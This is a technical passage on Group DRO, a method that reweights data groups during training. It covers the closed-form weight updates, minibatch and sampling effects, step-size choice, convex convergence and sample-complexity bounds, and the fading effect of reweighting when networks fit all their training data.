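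$$q_g^{(t)}=\frac{q_g^{(0)}\,e^{\eta_q S_g^{(t)}}}{\sum_{h} q_h^{(0)}\,e^{\eta_q S_h^{(t)}}},\qquad S_g^{(t)}=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell_g^{(s)}.$$

With equal starting weights, $q_g$ is therefore proportional to the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the group's summed past losses. For any two groups $a$ and $b$, this gives

$$\frac{q_a^{(t)}}{q_b^{(t)}}=e^{\eta_q\left(S_a^{(t)}-S_b^{(t)}\right)}.$$

The weights depend only on the differences between the groups' summed losses, so adding the same amount to every group's loss doesn't change them. Doubling all the losses has the same effect on the weights as doubling $\eta_q$. The formula also applies to Algorithm 1 if each group's sum includes only the steps at which that group was drawn.

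The sum of a group's past losses also equals $t$ times their average, so as $t$ grows, a fixed difference in average loss puts more and more of the weight on the group with the highest average. The soft rule then approaches Oren and colleagues' rule of choosing that group outright, unless the groups' summed losses stay close together.

A loss from the first step counts as much as one from the latest, so the weights can be slow to respond when another group becomes the worst. Suppose groups 1 and 4 swap losses after step 500, so that group 1 has a loss of 1.5 and group 4 has 0.1. Group 4's summed loss is then 700 higher than group 1's, and the difference shrinks by only 1.4 per step. After another 100 steps, group 1 has 0.4% of the weight and group 4 still has 99%. The two weights become equal only at step 1,000, 500 steps after the swap, whereas group 4 needed just 88 steps to gain a majority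 of the weight from an equal start.

Such a complete swap is unlikely, but the method inherently causes smaller delays. In the two-group game, B's weight rises while B has the larger loss, so it is still rising as the model approaches the point where the losses are equal. If the weight is already too high by then, the model moves past that point. B's weight falls only after A's loss becomes larger.

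### What happens when the losses approach zero

When every group's loss is zero, line 3 multiplies each weight by $e^0=1$, so the weights do not change. The update has no term that moves them back towards equality.

The group weights also settle if the losses shrink fast enough without reaching zero. Suppose the four losses start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5 and fall by 1% per step. Each group's summed loss then approaches 100 times its starting loss, because $1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots=100$. The weights therefore approach the values they would have after 100 steps at the starting losses, with 0.540 on group 4. In general, the weights settle at positive values exactly when all the differences $S_a^{(t)}-S_b^{(t)}$ settle at finite values, which always happens if the sums themselves have finite limits.

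If the losses decay more slowly, the weights can keep drifting. When group $g$'s loss shrinks like $c_g/t$, its sum over training steps grows without limit, roughly like $c_g\ln t$, and the ratio of group $a$'s weight to group $b$'s grows like $t^{\eta_q(c_a-c_b)}$. With $\eta_q=0.01$ and $c_a-c_b=1$, that ratio rises by only 7% between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, so the weights look constant on an ordinary plot.

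In several theorems of *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) assume that the weight of every training example converges to a positive constant. They checked this for Group DRO by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The training loss went to zero and the group weights levelled off, as the formula predicts when the sums are finite.

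Frozen weights show which groups were slow to fit during training, not which groups the model will get wrong on new data. If the network memorises a group of 56 images within a few epochs, that group's summed training loss stays small, even if the network has learned almost nothing useful about new examples of the group.

### Minibatches and absent groups

Sagawa and colleagues state the algorithm for one example at a time, but they trained with minibatches, small sets of examples that share one update. They used 128 images per batch for the ResNet50 and 32 sentence pairs for BERT, the language network they trained on MultiNLI. The library's default for BERT was eight, but they found that using 32 made optimisation less noisy and slightly improved worst-group accuracy. The image runs also used momentum, which blends earlier gradients into each model step.

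For each batch, the public code in *algorithms/groupDRO.py source* averages the losses within each group, multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of its average loss times the step size, and rescales the weights. As in Algorithm 1, it then uses the new weights to update the model, taking a gradient step on $\sum_g q_g\bar\ell_g$, where $q_g$ is the group's new weight and $\bar\ell_g$ is its average loss in the batch. The code treats the losses as fixed numbers in the weight update, so the model step does not differentiate through the weights. A group with no training examples starts at zero weight and stays there because the update multiplies the existing weight.

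Averaging within groups removes the effect of group size as long as every group appears in the batch, but small groups are often missing. If we draw 128 Waterbirds images at random from the training set, the chance of getting no waterbirds on land is about 22%. For blond men in CelebA, the chance is 33%.

In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) count a group's loss as zero when it is absent from a batch. The weights of the groups that are present grow, and rescaling then reduces the absent group's weight, whether or not the model handles that group well. In one of their tasks, each group combines a patient's gender with one of four diagnoses. Only five of the 734 training scans show squamous cell carcinoma in women, while 125 show adenocarcinoma in women. With random batches of eight scans, the squamous group would appear in about 5% of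 batches and the adenocarcinoma group in 78%. The squamous group would need an average loss about 15 times as high to keep its weight from falling relative to the adenocarcinoma group's.

Group-balanced sampling, which draws every group equally often, mostly solves this problem. The code in *algorithms/groupDRO.py source* will not run without it, and the sample commands in the repository of Sagawa and colleagues include an option whose name refers to reweighting groups. A balanced batch of 128 Waterbirds images has about 32 from each group, while a random batch has only one or two waterbirds on land. Averages over 32 images are much less noisy than averages over one or two. The drawback is that 4,795 balanced draws show each waterbird-on-land image about 21 times and only about a third of the landbirds on land.

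Some software also keeps a moving average of each group's loss. ShortcutDetector's *GroupDRO API Reference* describes a tool that looks for spurious correlations by training a small classifier on features from another network. The tool's gamma setting controls this average and defaults to 0.1. The sample commands for the two image tasks in the repository of Sagawa and colleagues use the same name and value. The average is usually updated as $h_g\leftarrow(1-\gamma)h_g+\gamma\bar\ell_g$. If the weight update used $h_g$ in place of $\bar\ell_g$, one unusual batch would affect the weights more gradually. The weights would still depend on losses from much earlier in training, because each loss would eventually add its full value to the sum, spread over several steps.

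GOOD, a software library for graph data, has code under the name GroupDRO that removes this memory altogether. It resets the weights to equal values at every batch, multiplies each by the exponential of its current loss, and skips absent groups. The model then descends a smoothed maximum of the batch losses,

$$\frac{1}{\eta_q}\ln\sum_{g}e^{\eta_q\bar\ell_g}.$$

The weights respond immediately to the current losses but don't accumulate over training steps. With the four losses from the earlier example and the setting of 0.1 shown in the library's documentation, group 4 would get a weight of 0.274 at every step, however long its loss stayed at 1.5. Under Algorithm 1's accumulating rule, with $\eta_q$ set to 0.1 and all groups updated, its weight would reach 0.540 after ten steps. Results from this code are therefore results for a different algorithm, which weights the groups almost equally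 at a setting of 0.1.

The weight update takes little compute because it handles only one number per group, while the model step computes gradients for millions of parameters. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO's running time differed by less than 5% from that of ordinary training for the same number of epochs. That figure excludes the work of labelling the groups and the extra tuning runs.

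### Choosing the step size

A common value for $\eta_q$ is 0.01, which is the default in ShortcutDetector and the value Johnny and colleagues used for their CT scans. From the closed form, the ratio of one group's weight to another's grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, each time the first group's summed loss increases by $1/\eta_q$ relative to the second's. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, this takes 100 steps if the first group's loss is higher by 1 at each step.

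With batches of 128, one epoch is 38 steps on Waterbirds and 1,272 on CelebA, so 100 steps is long relative to an epoch only on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues trained the image networks for a single epoch in their early-stopping experiments. If $\eta_q$ was 0.01, a constant loss difference of 1 would have made one group's weight only about 1.5 times another's by the end of the Waterbirds run. In that case, most of the benefit on Waterbirds probably came from sampling the groups equally rather than from the adaptive weights. The weights had time to move much further on CelebA.

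A plot of the weights over time can show that the step size $\eta_q$ is badly chosen. When $\eta_q$ is too small, the weights stay near $1/m$ even though the group losses differ clearly. When it is too large, one group's weight rises rapidly towards 1, the other groups' losses rise, and the weight then moves to another group, so the curves swing widely and cross repeatedly. In the two-group game, with equal starting weights, $\theta=0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, B's weight rises smoothly to 0.6 if $\eta_q$ is below about 0.12 and overshoots if it is higher. At $\eta_q=1$ it oscillates with a period of about 20 steps, and each cycle is about a tenth the size of the one before. These figures assume exact losses. With minibatches, noise can keep the oscillation going.

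Johnny and colleagues report that on small datasets a large step size can also make the weights collapse onto a single hard group. They add a penalty meant to keep the weights near uniform, but in their published equations the penalty changes neither the weight update nor the model's gradient.

A group's weight can be near 1 even with a good step size. If the group has a high loss that no model can remove, the saddle point itself may put all the weight there, as it did in the two-group game with a floor of 1.5. Plotting the log ratio of two groups' weights next to their losses helps distinguish the possible causes. The line's slope per step is $\eta_q$ times the current loss difference, so a flat line means that the two losses are equal, possibly because both are zero. If the line keeps rising while the loss of the group gaining weight no longer falls, the extra weight is not helping that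 group, and a smaller $\eta_q$ would only delay the concentration. If the line swings up and down as the larger loss alternates between the two groups, a smaller $\eta_q$ should reduce the swings.

A group's weight at the end of training doesn't show whether the weight has settled or is still swinging, since it could be 0.7 in either case. ShortcutDetector reports the final weights and the accuracies at each epoch, and warns that groups of fewer than 20 examples may give unstable estimates. The code in *algorithms/groupDRO.py source* logs the weights during training.

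## Convergence guarantees for convex losses and their cost in samples

Updating the model and the group weights together works in the small two-group game, and Sagawa and colleagues proved a general guarantee for convex losses. If Algorithm 1 runs for long enough, the average of all the models it produces along the way has nearly the lowest possible worst-group loss. Later work has mostly studied how many training examples this guarantee requires and how fast that number grows with the number of groups $m$.

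### Why low regret leads to a saddle point

The argument treats the learner and the adversary as two players who meet in $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner plays a model $\theta_t$, the adversary plays weights $q_t$, and the weighted loss is $L(\theta_t,q_t)=\sum_g q_{t,g}L_g(\theta_t)$. A player's regret is the amount by which the best single move, chosen in hindsight and repeated in every round, would have beaten the moves actually played:

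$$R_\theta=\sum_{t=1}^T L(\theta_t,q_t)-\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^T L(\theta,q_t),\qquad R_q=\max_{q}\sum_{t=1}^T L(\theta_t,q)-\sum_{t=1}^T L(\theta_t,q_t).$$

Let $\bar\theta$ and $\bar q$ be the averages of the players' moves. The proof below is close to the short one that Soma and colleagues give.

1. The loss is convex in $\theta$, so the loss of the average model is at most the average loss of the models. Hence $\max_q L(\bar\theta,q)$ is at most $\frac1T\sum_t L(\theta_t,q_t)+\frac{R_q}{T}$.
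2. The loss is linear in $q$, so playing against $\bar q$ is the same as playing against the average of all the $q_t$. Hence $\min_\theta L(\theta,\bar q)$ equals $\frac1T\sum_t L(\theta_t,q_t)-\frac{R_\theta}{T}$.
3. Subtracting gives
$$\max_q L(\bar\theta,q)-\min_\theta L(\theta,\bar q)\ \le\ \frac{R_\theta+R_q}{T}.$$

If the right-hand side is small, neither player can gain much by deviating alone from $(\bar\theta,\bar q)$, so the pair is close to a saddle point. The minimax value, which is the lowest achievable worst-group loss, lies between the two terms on the left, so the worst-group loss of $\bar\theta$ exceeds it by at most the average regret.

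Suppose the two-group game, with losses $\theta^2$ for group A and $(\theta-1)^2+0.2$ for group B, runs for two rounds. The learner plays 0.3 and then 0.9, while the adversary puts a weight of 0.5 and then 0.7 on group B. The weighted loss is 0.39 in both rounds, or 0.78 in total. Each group's losses add up to 0.90, so any fixed weights would have given the adversary 0.90, and its regret is 0.12. The best fixed model, $\theta=0.6$, would have had a total loss of 0.72, so the learner's regret is 0.06. The bound on the error is then $0.18/2=0.09$. The models played have worst-group losses of 0.69 and 0.81, but their average, $\theta=0.6$, is exactly the minimax solution.

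Gradient descent and the exponentiated gradient update both have regret of at most order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds on bounded convex problems. Dividing by $T$ gives an error of order $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

### Proposition 2

The guarantee for Algorithm 1 is Proposition 2 of Sagawa and colleagues. It assumes that the parameters come from a convex set in which no vector is longer than $B_\Theta$. The loss on every example must be convex in $\theta$ and lie between 0 and $B_\ell$. It must also be $B_\nabla$-Lipschitz, which means that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $B_\nabla d$. Logistic regression meets these conditions if the inputs are bounded. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the worst-group loss of the averaged model minus the lowest achievable one. Then

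$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\ \le\ 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}},$$

where the expectation is over the algorithm's random draws and the logarithm is natural.

The bound falls to $\varepsilon$ when $T = 40m^2(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)/\varepsilon^2$. If $B_\Theta B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are both 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 153,000 single-example steps with four groups and about 84.5 million with 64, the number of groups in a supplementary CelebA experiment in the same paper. Most of the increase comes from $m^2$, which grows by a factor of 256, while the logarithm only triples.

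### Where the factor m comes from

Algorithm 1 sees one example per round, from a group it picks uniformly at random. To estimate all $m$ group losses without bias, it must multiply that example's loss by $m$. With four groups and a drawn loss of 1.5, the estimate is 6 for the drawn group and 0 for the other three, which is correct on average because each group is drawn a quarter of the time. The gradient estimate for the model is likewise $m\,q_g\nabla\ell$. The published algorithm omits both factors of $m$, which amounts to folding them into the step sizes. The proof bounds the squared sizes of the two estimates by $m^2B_\ell^2$ and $m^2B_\nabla^2$. These terms appear under a square root in the error bound, which gives the bound a factor of $m$.

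Part of this factor seems to come from the proof rather than the algorithm. The gradient estimate has length $mB_\nabla$ only when the drawn group holds all the weight, and uniform sampling draws that group with probability $1/m$. Averaged over the draw, the squared length is at most $mB_\nabla^2\sum_g q_g^2$, which never exceeds $mB_\nabla^2$. A similar average helps with the adversary's estimate, provided no single update is too large. Carmon and Hausler (2022) reduced the number of examples by a factor of $m$ by clipping the adversary's estimates, though their result holds only in expectation.

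Uniform sampling is still wasteful. If one of 64 groups has nearly all the weight, 63 out of 64 draws hardly move the model.

### One example from every group

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, an extended version of a 2023 conference paper, avoid the problem by drawing one example from every group in each round. They update the model and all the weights with stochastic mirror descent, the family of methods that includes both gradient descent and the exponentiated gradient update. No estimate has to count $m$-fold any more. For convex group losses, individual losses between 0 and 1 and gradients no larger than $G$, the expected error is at most

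$$2\sqrt{\frac{10\,(D^2G^2+\log m)}{T}},$$

where $D$ measures the size of the parameter set. A round now costs $m$ examples, so the total is of order $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$, against $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ for Algorithm 1. With equal constants the saving is a factor of exactly $m$: four times fewer examples for four groups and 64 times fewer for 64.

Group-balanced minibatches already do something similar, since they give a direct estimate of every group's loss at nearly every step. The extra factor of $m$ is therefore a weakness of the single-example algorithm in the theorem, and it matters much less in the usual code.

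The theorem also gives step sizes. For four groups, an error of 0.1 and $DG=1$, the adversary's step size $\eta_q$ is 0.012, close to the common default of 0.01. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since the prescribed value shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ and a run 100 times as long would require 0.0012. If $T$ is unknown in advance, a version with decreasing step sizes gives a guarantee at every round, but with an extra factor of order $\log t$ in the error after $t$ rounds.

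### The adversary as a bandit player

Soma and colleagues had kept to one example per round but changed how the algorithm picks the group, drawing group $g$ with probability $q_g$. The adversary then faces a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among $m$ slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played. Here the machines are groups and the payouts are losses.

Drawing from $q$ takes care of the model's side completely. High-weight groups come up more often, so the plain gradient $\nabla\ell$ is already an unbiased estimate and its length never exceeds $G$. For the adversary, the estimated loss is $\ell/q_g$ for the drawn group and zero for the rest. In the algorithm GDRO-EXP3, named after the bandit method EXP3, the weight update becomes

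$$q'_g=q_g\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta_q\,\ell}{q_g}\Big),$$

followed by the usual rescaling. With $\eta_q=0.01$ and a loss of 1.5, a group with a weight of 0.25 grows by 6% before rescaling, while a group with a weight of 0.01 grows four and a half times. Neglected groups are rarely drawn and then make large jumps. If the proof weights each squared estimate by $q_g$, however, its average is at most $mM^2$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss.

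The stated bound on the expected error is $\sqrt{2(G^2D^2+2M^2m\log m)/T}$, where $D$ is now the diameter of the parameter set. A second algorithm, GDRO-TINF, replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the weight update with one built from the square roots of the weights (the Tsallis entropy). Each step then requires solving an equation in one unknown, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{2(G^2D^2+4M^2m)/T}$. This bound is smaller than the first only when there are at least eight groups. For Waterbirds, which has four, the term containing $m$ is $16M^2$ for GDRO-TINF and about $11M^2$ for GDRO-EXP3.

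In their 2022 experiments, Soma and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the Adult census dataset, predicting high incomes with six groups defined by race and gender, and on synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups. Both new algorithms converged faster than Algorithm 1, and on the synthetic data their lead grew with the number of groups. Because plain EXP3 varies so much between runs, they replaced it with a more stable variant, EXP3P. The experiments therefore do not test exactly the algorithm in the theorem.

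### A floor of order m

Soma and colleagues prove that for any method that sees $T$ examples, there is a convex problem on which its expected error is at least of order $GD/\sqrt T$ or $M\sqrt{m/T}$, whichever is larger. For fixed loss and gradient limits, any algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ examples to guarantee an expected error of $\varepsilon$, so the number needed grows at least in proportion to $m$.

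Their construction has a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The first $m-1$ groups have an expected loss of $\delta(1-\theta)+\frac12$ and the last group has $\delta\theta+\frac12$, where each $\frac12$ comes from a fair coin that adds 0 or 1 to the loss. The best choice is $\theta=\frac12$. If the coin of one of the first $m-1$ groups is instead biased so that the group's expected loss rises by $\delta$, the best choice becomes $\theta=1$. Every $\theta$ gives a worst-group loss at least $\delta/4$ above optimal in one of these two cases. Any of the first $m-1$ coins could be the biased one, so an algorithm must test them all. Telling a fair coin from one with bias $\delta$ takes about $1/\delta^2$ tosses, so testing all $m-1$ takes about $m/\delta^2$.

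### The objection about dependence between rounds

Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the proof of GDRO-TINF's upper bound, which would otherwise match the lower bound up to a constant. The 2022 theorem bounds the expected error against any comparison weights $q$ fixed independently of the run. But the proof needs a bound against the worst weights for $\bar\theta$, which depend on the same random draws that produced $\bar\theta$.

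This matters because taking a maximum favours values whose noise happens to be high. If two fair coins each pay $+1$ or $-1$, either coin chosen before the toss has an expected payout of zero, but the better of the two, chosen afterwards, pays 0.5 on average. A bound for each fixed choice therefore does not cover the best choice in hindsight.

Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in a 2022 method by Haghtalab and colleagues, which draws one example per group and reuses those examples for $m$ rounds. The model soon depends on the examples, so its losses on them are no longer unbiased estimates of the group losses. Haghtalab and colleagues changed their method in 2023, after the objection.

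The repair has a part for each player. For the learner, the proof adds an imaginary player that updates its own model using only the errors in the gradient estimates. This "ghost" chooses each model before the next draw, so the errors neither help nor hurt it on average. The ghost also has low regret, so no model chosen in hindsight can gain much more from the errors than the ghost does.

For the adversary, Zhang and colleagues use the bandit algorithm Exp3-IX. It works with $1-\ell$ as a cost and estimates the cost of the drawn group as

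$$\frac{1-\ell}{q_g+\gamma},$$

with a small positive $\gamma$. The drawn group now loses weight before rescaling, and loses less of it if its loss is high. The added $\gamma$ makes the estimate slightly too low on average but stops it from exceeding $1/\gamma$, however small $q_g$ is. With that limit, the regret bound holds with high probability even if the learner reacts to the adversary's earlier moves. A high-probability bound can cover all $m$ corners of the simplex at once, and the worst weights in hindsight are always at a corner.

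The table gives the number of examples each bound requires for an expected error of 0.1, assuming losses are at most 1 and the product of the size and gradient constants is 1.

| Algorithm | Examples per round | Order of the total | 4 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 of Sagawa and colleagues | 1 | $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ | 153,000 | 84.5 million |
| Mirror descent of Zhang and colleagues | $m$ | $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$ | 38,000 | 1.3 million |
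| Exp3-IX version of Zhang and colleagues | 1 | $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$ | 38,000 | 463,000 |

These are upper bounds from different proofs, so the difference between the last two rows does not show which algorithm is faster in practice.

A factor of $\log m$, about 4.2 for 64 groups, remains between these results and the lower bound. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the Tsallis entropy can remove it here. Even in ordinary bandit problems, that improvement has been proved only for opponents who fix their moves in advance, and Audibert and Bubeck conjectured in 2010 that it is impossible otherwise. Bai, Sun and colleagues still gave $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$ as the best known result in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks* (October 2026). Two of them co-wrote the objection, and the paper cites a 2025 version of Soma's paper alongside the 2022 version that the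 objection addresses. The objection doesn't affect the lower bound, because its proof doesn't involve any particular algorithm.

### Few difficult groups and unequal amounts of data

The lower bound uses groups whose losses are almost equal, so any of them might be the worst. In *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024) study problems where only a few groups could be the worst at any given $\theta$. They call a problem $(\lambda,\beta)$-sparse if, at every $\theta$, there is a set of at most $\beta$ groups whose losses are all at least $\lambda$ higher than those of the remaining groups. The set may change with $\theta$.

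For example, adding 62 groups with zero loss to the two-group game, again with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, gives a 64-group problem that is $(0.23,2)$-sparse. Near $\theta=0.6$, the losses of groups A and B are both far above the rest, and near 0 or 1, one of them is far above all the others. Checking the values in between shows that the gap is at least 0.23 at every $\theta$.

The algorithm first draws a fixed sample from every group and uses it in each round to find the groups currently in contention. The adversary then chooses only among those. Up to logarithms, the number of examples is

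$$\frac{mn}{\lambda^2}+\frac{G^2D^2+\beta}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters. For small $\varepsilon$ the second term dominates, and it contains $\beta=2$ where the worst-case bound has $m=64$. Nguyen and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound and also give versions that do not need to know $\lambda$. All of this assumes convex, Lipschitz losses between 0 and 1 and a bounded parameter set. The first term would be hopeless for a network with millions of parameters, although one of their other bounds does not depend on $n$. Groups that tie at the minimax solution all count towards $\beta$, so a problem in which most groups end up equally hard gains nothing.

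The results so far assume an unlimited supply of examples from every group. Zhang and colleagues also consider fixed budgets, with $n_i$ examples from group $i$. One method includes each group in a round with probability proportional to its budget, and gives an error on group $i$ of order $\sqrt{n_1\log m}/n_i$, where $n_1$ is the largest budget. Another uses larger minibatches for larger groups and gives an error of order $(1/n_{\min}+1/\sqrt{n_i})\log m$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest budget. With the Waterbirds counts, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these errors are about 1.06 and 0.15 for the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land. Learning from that group alone would give about 0.13, so the minibatch method loses little there. However, both analyses scale each group's loss by a different factor, so the objective is no longer the plain worst-group loss.

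### Decentralised training, least squares and a single neuron

Bai and colleagues treat each group as a worker that holds its own data and communicates only with its neighbours in a network. Earlier decentralised methods added a penalty that pulled the group weights towards a reference, so their guarantees did not apply to the original worst-group objective. Those guarantees also covered only the average of all the workers' models, which no single worker has. The new algorithms give each worker's own averaged model an expected error of order $\sqrt{\log m/T}$. The proof requires convex group losses, individual losses between 0 and 1, bounded gradients, a bounded parameter set and a connected network. It also requires several rounds of communication per update, and more rounds when the network is less well connected. On a ring with the mixing weights used in the experiments, the number of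 rounds grows roughly like $m\log m$ for the faster of the two communication schemes. The experiments trained only linear classifiers, including one on features from a frozen image network. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so the updates to the group weights used a version capped at 5 and divided by 5.

For linear regression on a fixed dataset, methods that exploit the quadratic loss can need fewer than $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, give a method that finds a model whose worst root-mean-square error over the groups is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best. Ignoring logarithms, it takes about $\min(r,m)^{1/3}\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ steps, where $r$ is the rank of the data matrix, which is at most the number of input features. Each step solves a linear system, which takes far more computation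 than one stochastic gradient. The number of steps does not depend on how badly scaled the features are, and duplicating every group does not increase it once $m$ exceeds $r$. The standard alternative, an interior-point method, needs about $\sqrt m\log(1/\varepsilon)$ such steps. If the rank is at least $m$, the new bound is better only for $\varepsilon$ above roughly $m^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 groups and 0.35 for 64. These thresholds ignore logarithms, and the new bound includes one raised to the power 14/3.

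Guarantees beyond convex losses are much weaker. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, analyse a model $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ with a known activation function $\sigma$, such as the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The squared loss of even this one neuron is not convex in $w$. Their algorithm uses about $md/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total for inputs with $d$ features. With high probability it finds a $\hat w$ for which

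$$\lVert\hat w-w_*\rVert_2^2\ \le\ C\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon,$$

where $w_*$ is the robust solution, OPT is its loss on its worst group, and $C$ is a constant above 1. The labels can be arbitrarily wrong, but in every group the inputs must rarely take extreme values and must vary in all directions, even among the inputs that activate the neuron clearly. If OPT is zero, the algorithm gets as close to $w_*$ as desired. If OPT is large, the guarantee may mean little. No polynomial-time algorithm can bring the loss itself down to $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ in this setting, even with one group.

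General methods for non-convex minimax problems guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Cao and colleagues note that such a point may not give a good neuron, even without group shifts.

### From the theorems to trained networks

The first step of the regret argument fails for deep networks because their losses are not convex in the parameters. Under a convex loss, averaging the parameters of several models gives a model whose loss is no higher than their average loss, but averaging the parameters of two good deep networks can give a bad one. $\bar\theta$ could therefore perform badly on every group even if each player has low regret.

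In practice, people keep a single set of parameters from the end of training or from the best epoch. For their benchmark, Sagawa and colleagues chose the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Proposition 2 covers neither this choice nor their use of minibatches and momentum. Even for convex losses, the latest model can be much worse than the average. Suppose groups A and B have losses $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, and training starts at $\theta=0.7$ with equal weights, exact losses and small steps. The model then swings between about 0.7 and 0.3 indefinitely, and its worst-group loss returns to 0.7 twice in every cycle. At each step, the log ratio of B's weight to A's changes by $\eta_q(1-2\theta)$. This ratio stays bounded, so the average of $1-2\theta$ approaches zero and the average model approaches the solution, 0.5. In the quadratic two-group game, the curvature of the losses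 damps the swings, so the latest model converges too.

The meaning of $L_g$ in the theorem depends on where the examples come from. If every draw is new, $L_g$ is the expected loss on the whole population, and Proposition 2 covers future data. Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, and uniform sampling over four groups uses them up in about 224 steps. With the constants from the table, the bound at that point is 2.6, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 1. After that, the algorithm has to reuse images. More steps can then make the bound arbitrarily small, but $L_g$ is now the average loss on the training images. A network that fits all of them has almost no optimisation error but can still misclassify new waterbirds on land.

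## Why reweighting stops mattering when the network fits all its training data

Group DRO adjusts its weights according to training losses, and a network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group. Sagawa and colleagues tested this case in 2019 by using ordinary settings and training for a long time, with 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The ResNet50 had its usual weak L2 penalty and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. BERT had dropout, which switches off random units during training, but no L2 penalty.

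| Dataset | Worst-group training accuracy, ERM | Worst-group training accuracy, Group DRO | Worst-group test accuracy, ERM | Worst-group test accuracy, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |

Average test accuracy differed between the two methods by at most half a percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that Group DRO brought "no improvements on worst-group test accuracies", because the worst group's training loss was already close to zero under ERM. That conclusion fits the results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but not on Waterbirds, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points. If waterbirds on land were the worst group in both runs, the gain is about 108 more correct answers on 642 test images. Each of the two worst-group accuracies has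 a standard error of about 2 points, so random variation in the test images cannot explain the gain. Differences between training runs might explain part of it, since the paper gives only one figure per setting.

The tie on CelebA is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test set has only 180 blond men. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the comparison could miss a real gain of several points.

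If every group's loss is zero, then so is every weighted sum of the losses, and the model is optimal for ERM, for Group DRO and for any fixed weighting. But an overparameterised network can fit the training data in many ways, and these solutions differ on new examples. A training procedure's tendency to reach a particular solution is called its implicit bias. Group weights change the direction of every training step, so they could lead to a different solution with the same loss. Finding out whether they do takes both experiments and theory.

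### Fixed weights fade during long training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, studied the simpler case of fixed class weights. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained each network for 1,000 epochs.

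Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the two, even though the relative weight varied 65,536-fold. The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label, while networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% is somewhat inflated by comparison, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which removes much of the randomness between runs.

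The effect of the weights began to fade well after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy, and it took longer to fade when the weights were more extreme. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the share of test pairs it labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilise under the more extreme weights, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

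Cats and dogs may be so easy to tell apart that the same classifier is best under any weights. To test whether this explained the result, Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label. The network could still fit all the training images, and the weights still made little difference.

Byrd and Lipton found an exception when they trained a residual network, the same type of network as ResNet50. The weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs if the network used batch normalisation, but the effect disappeared without it. They could only speculate about the reason. An L2 penalty also preserved some of the effect, while dropout did not.

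### Squared loss: every weighting reaches the same point

Zhai and colleagues extended the question from fixed weights to any method that, at each step, gives every training example a weight and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. ERM is one such method, with constant, equal weights. Group DRO is another, because it divides each group's current weight equally among the group's examples.

Their simplest result concerns a linear model, $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$, with the squared loss $\frac12(\theta\cdot x-y)^2$. If example $i$ has weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$, the update is

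$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}+\eta_\theta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(y_i-\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i\big)\,x_i .$$

The weight and the error in each term are scalars, so every step adds a multiple of each input $x_i$ to the parameters. However the weights change, the total movement $\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}$ stays in the span of the inputs, the set of all their linear combinations.

Suppose the $n$ inputs are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Fitting all $n$ targets from a given starting point then means solving $n$ independent equations for the $n$ multiples, and there is exactly one solution. If the training loss goes to zero, the model must converge to that solution, so the weights affect only the path it takes.

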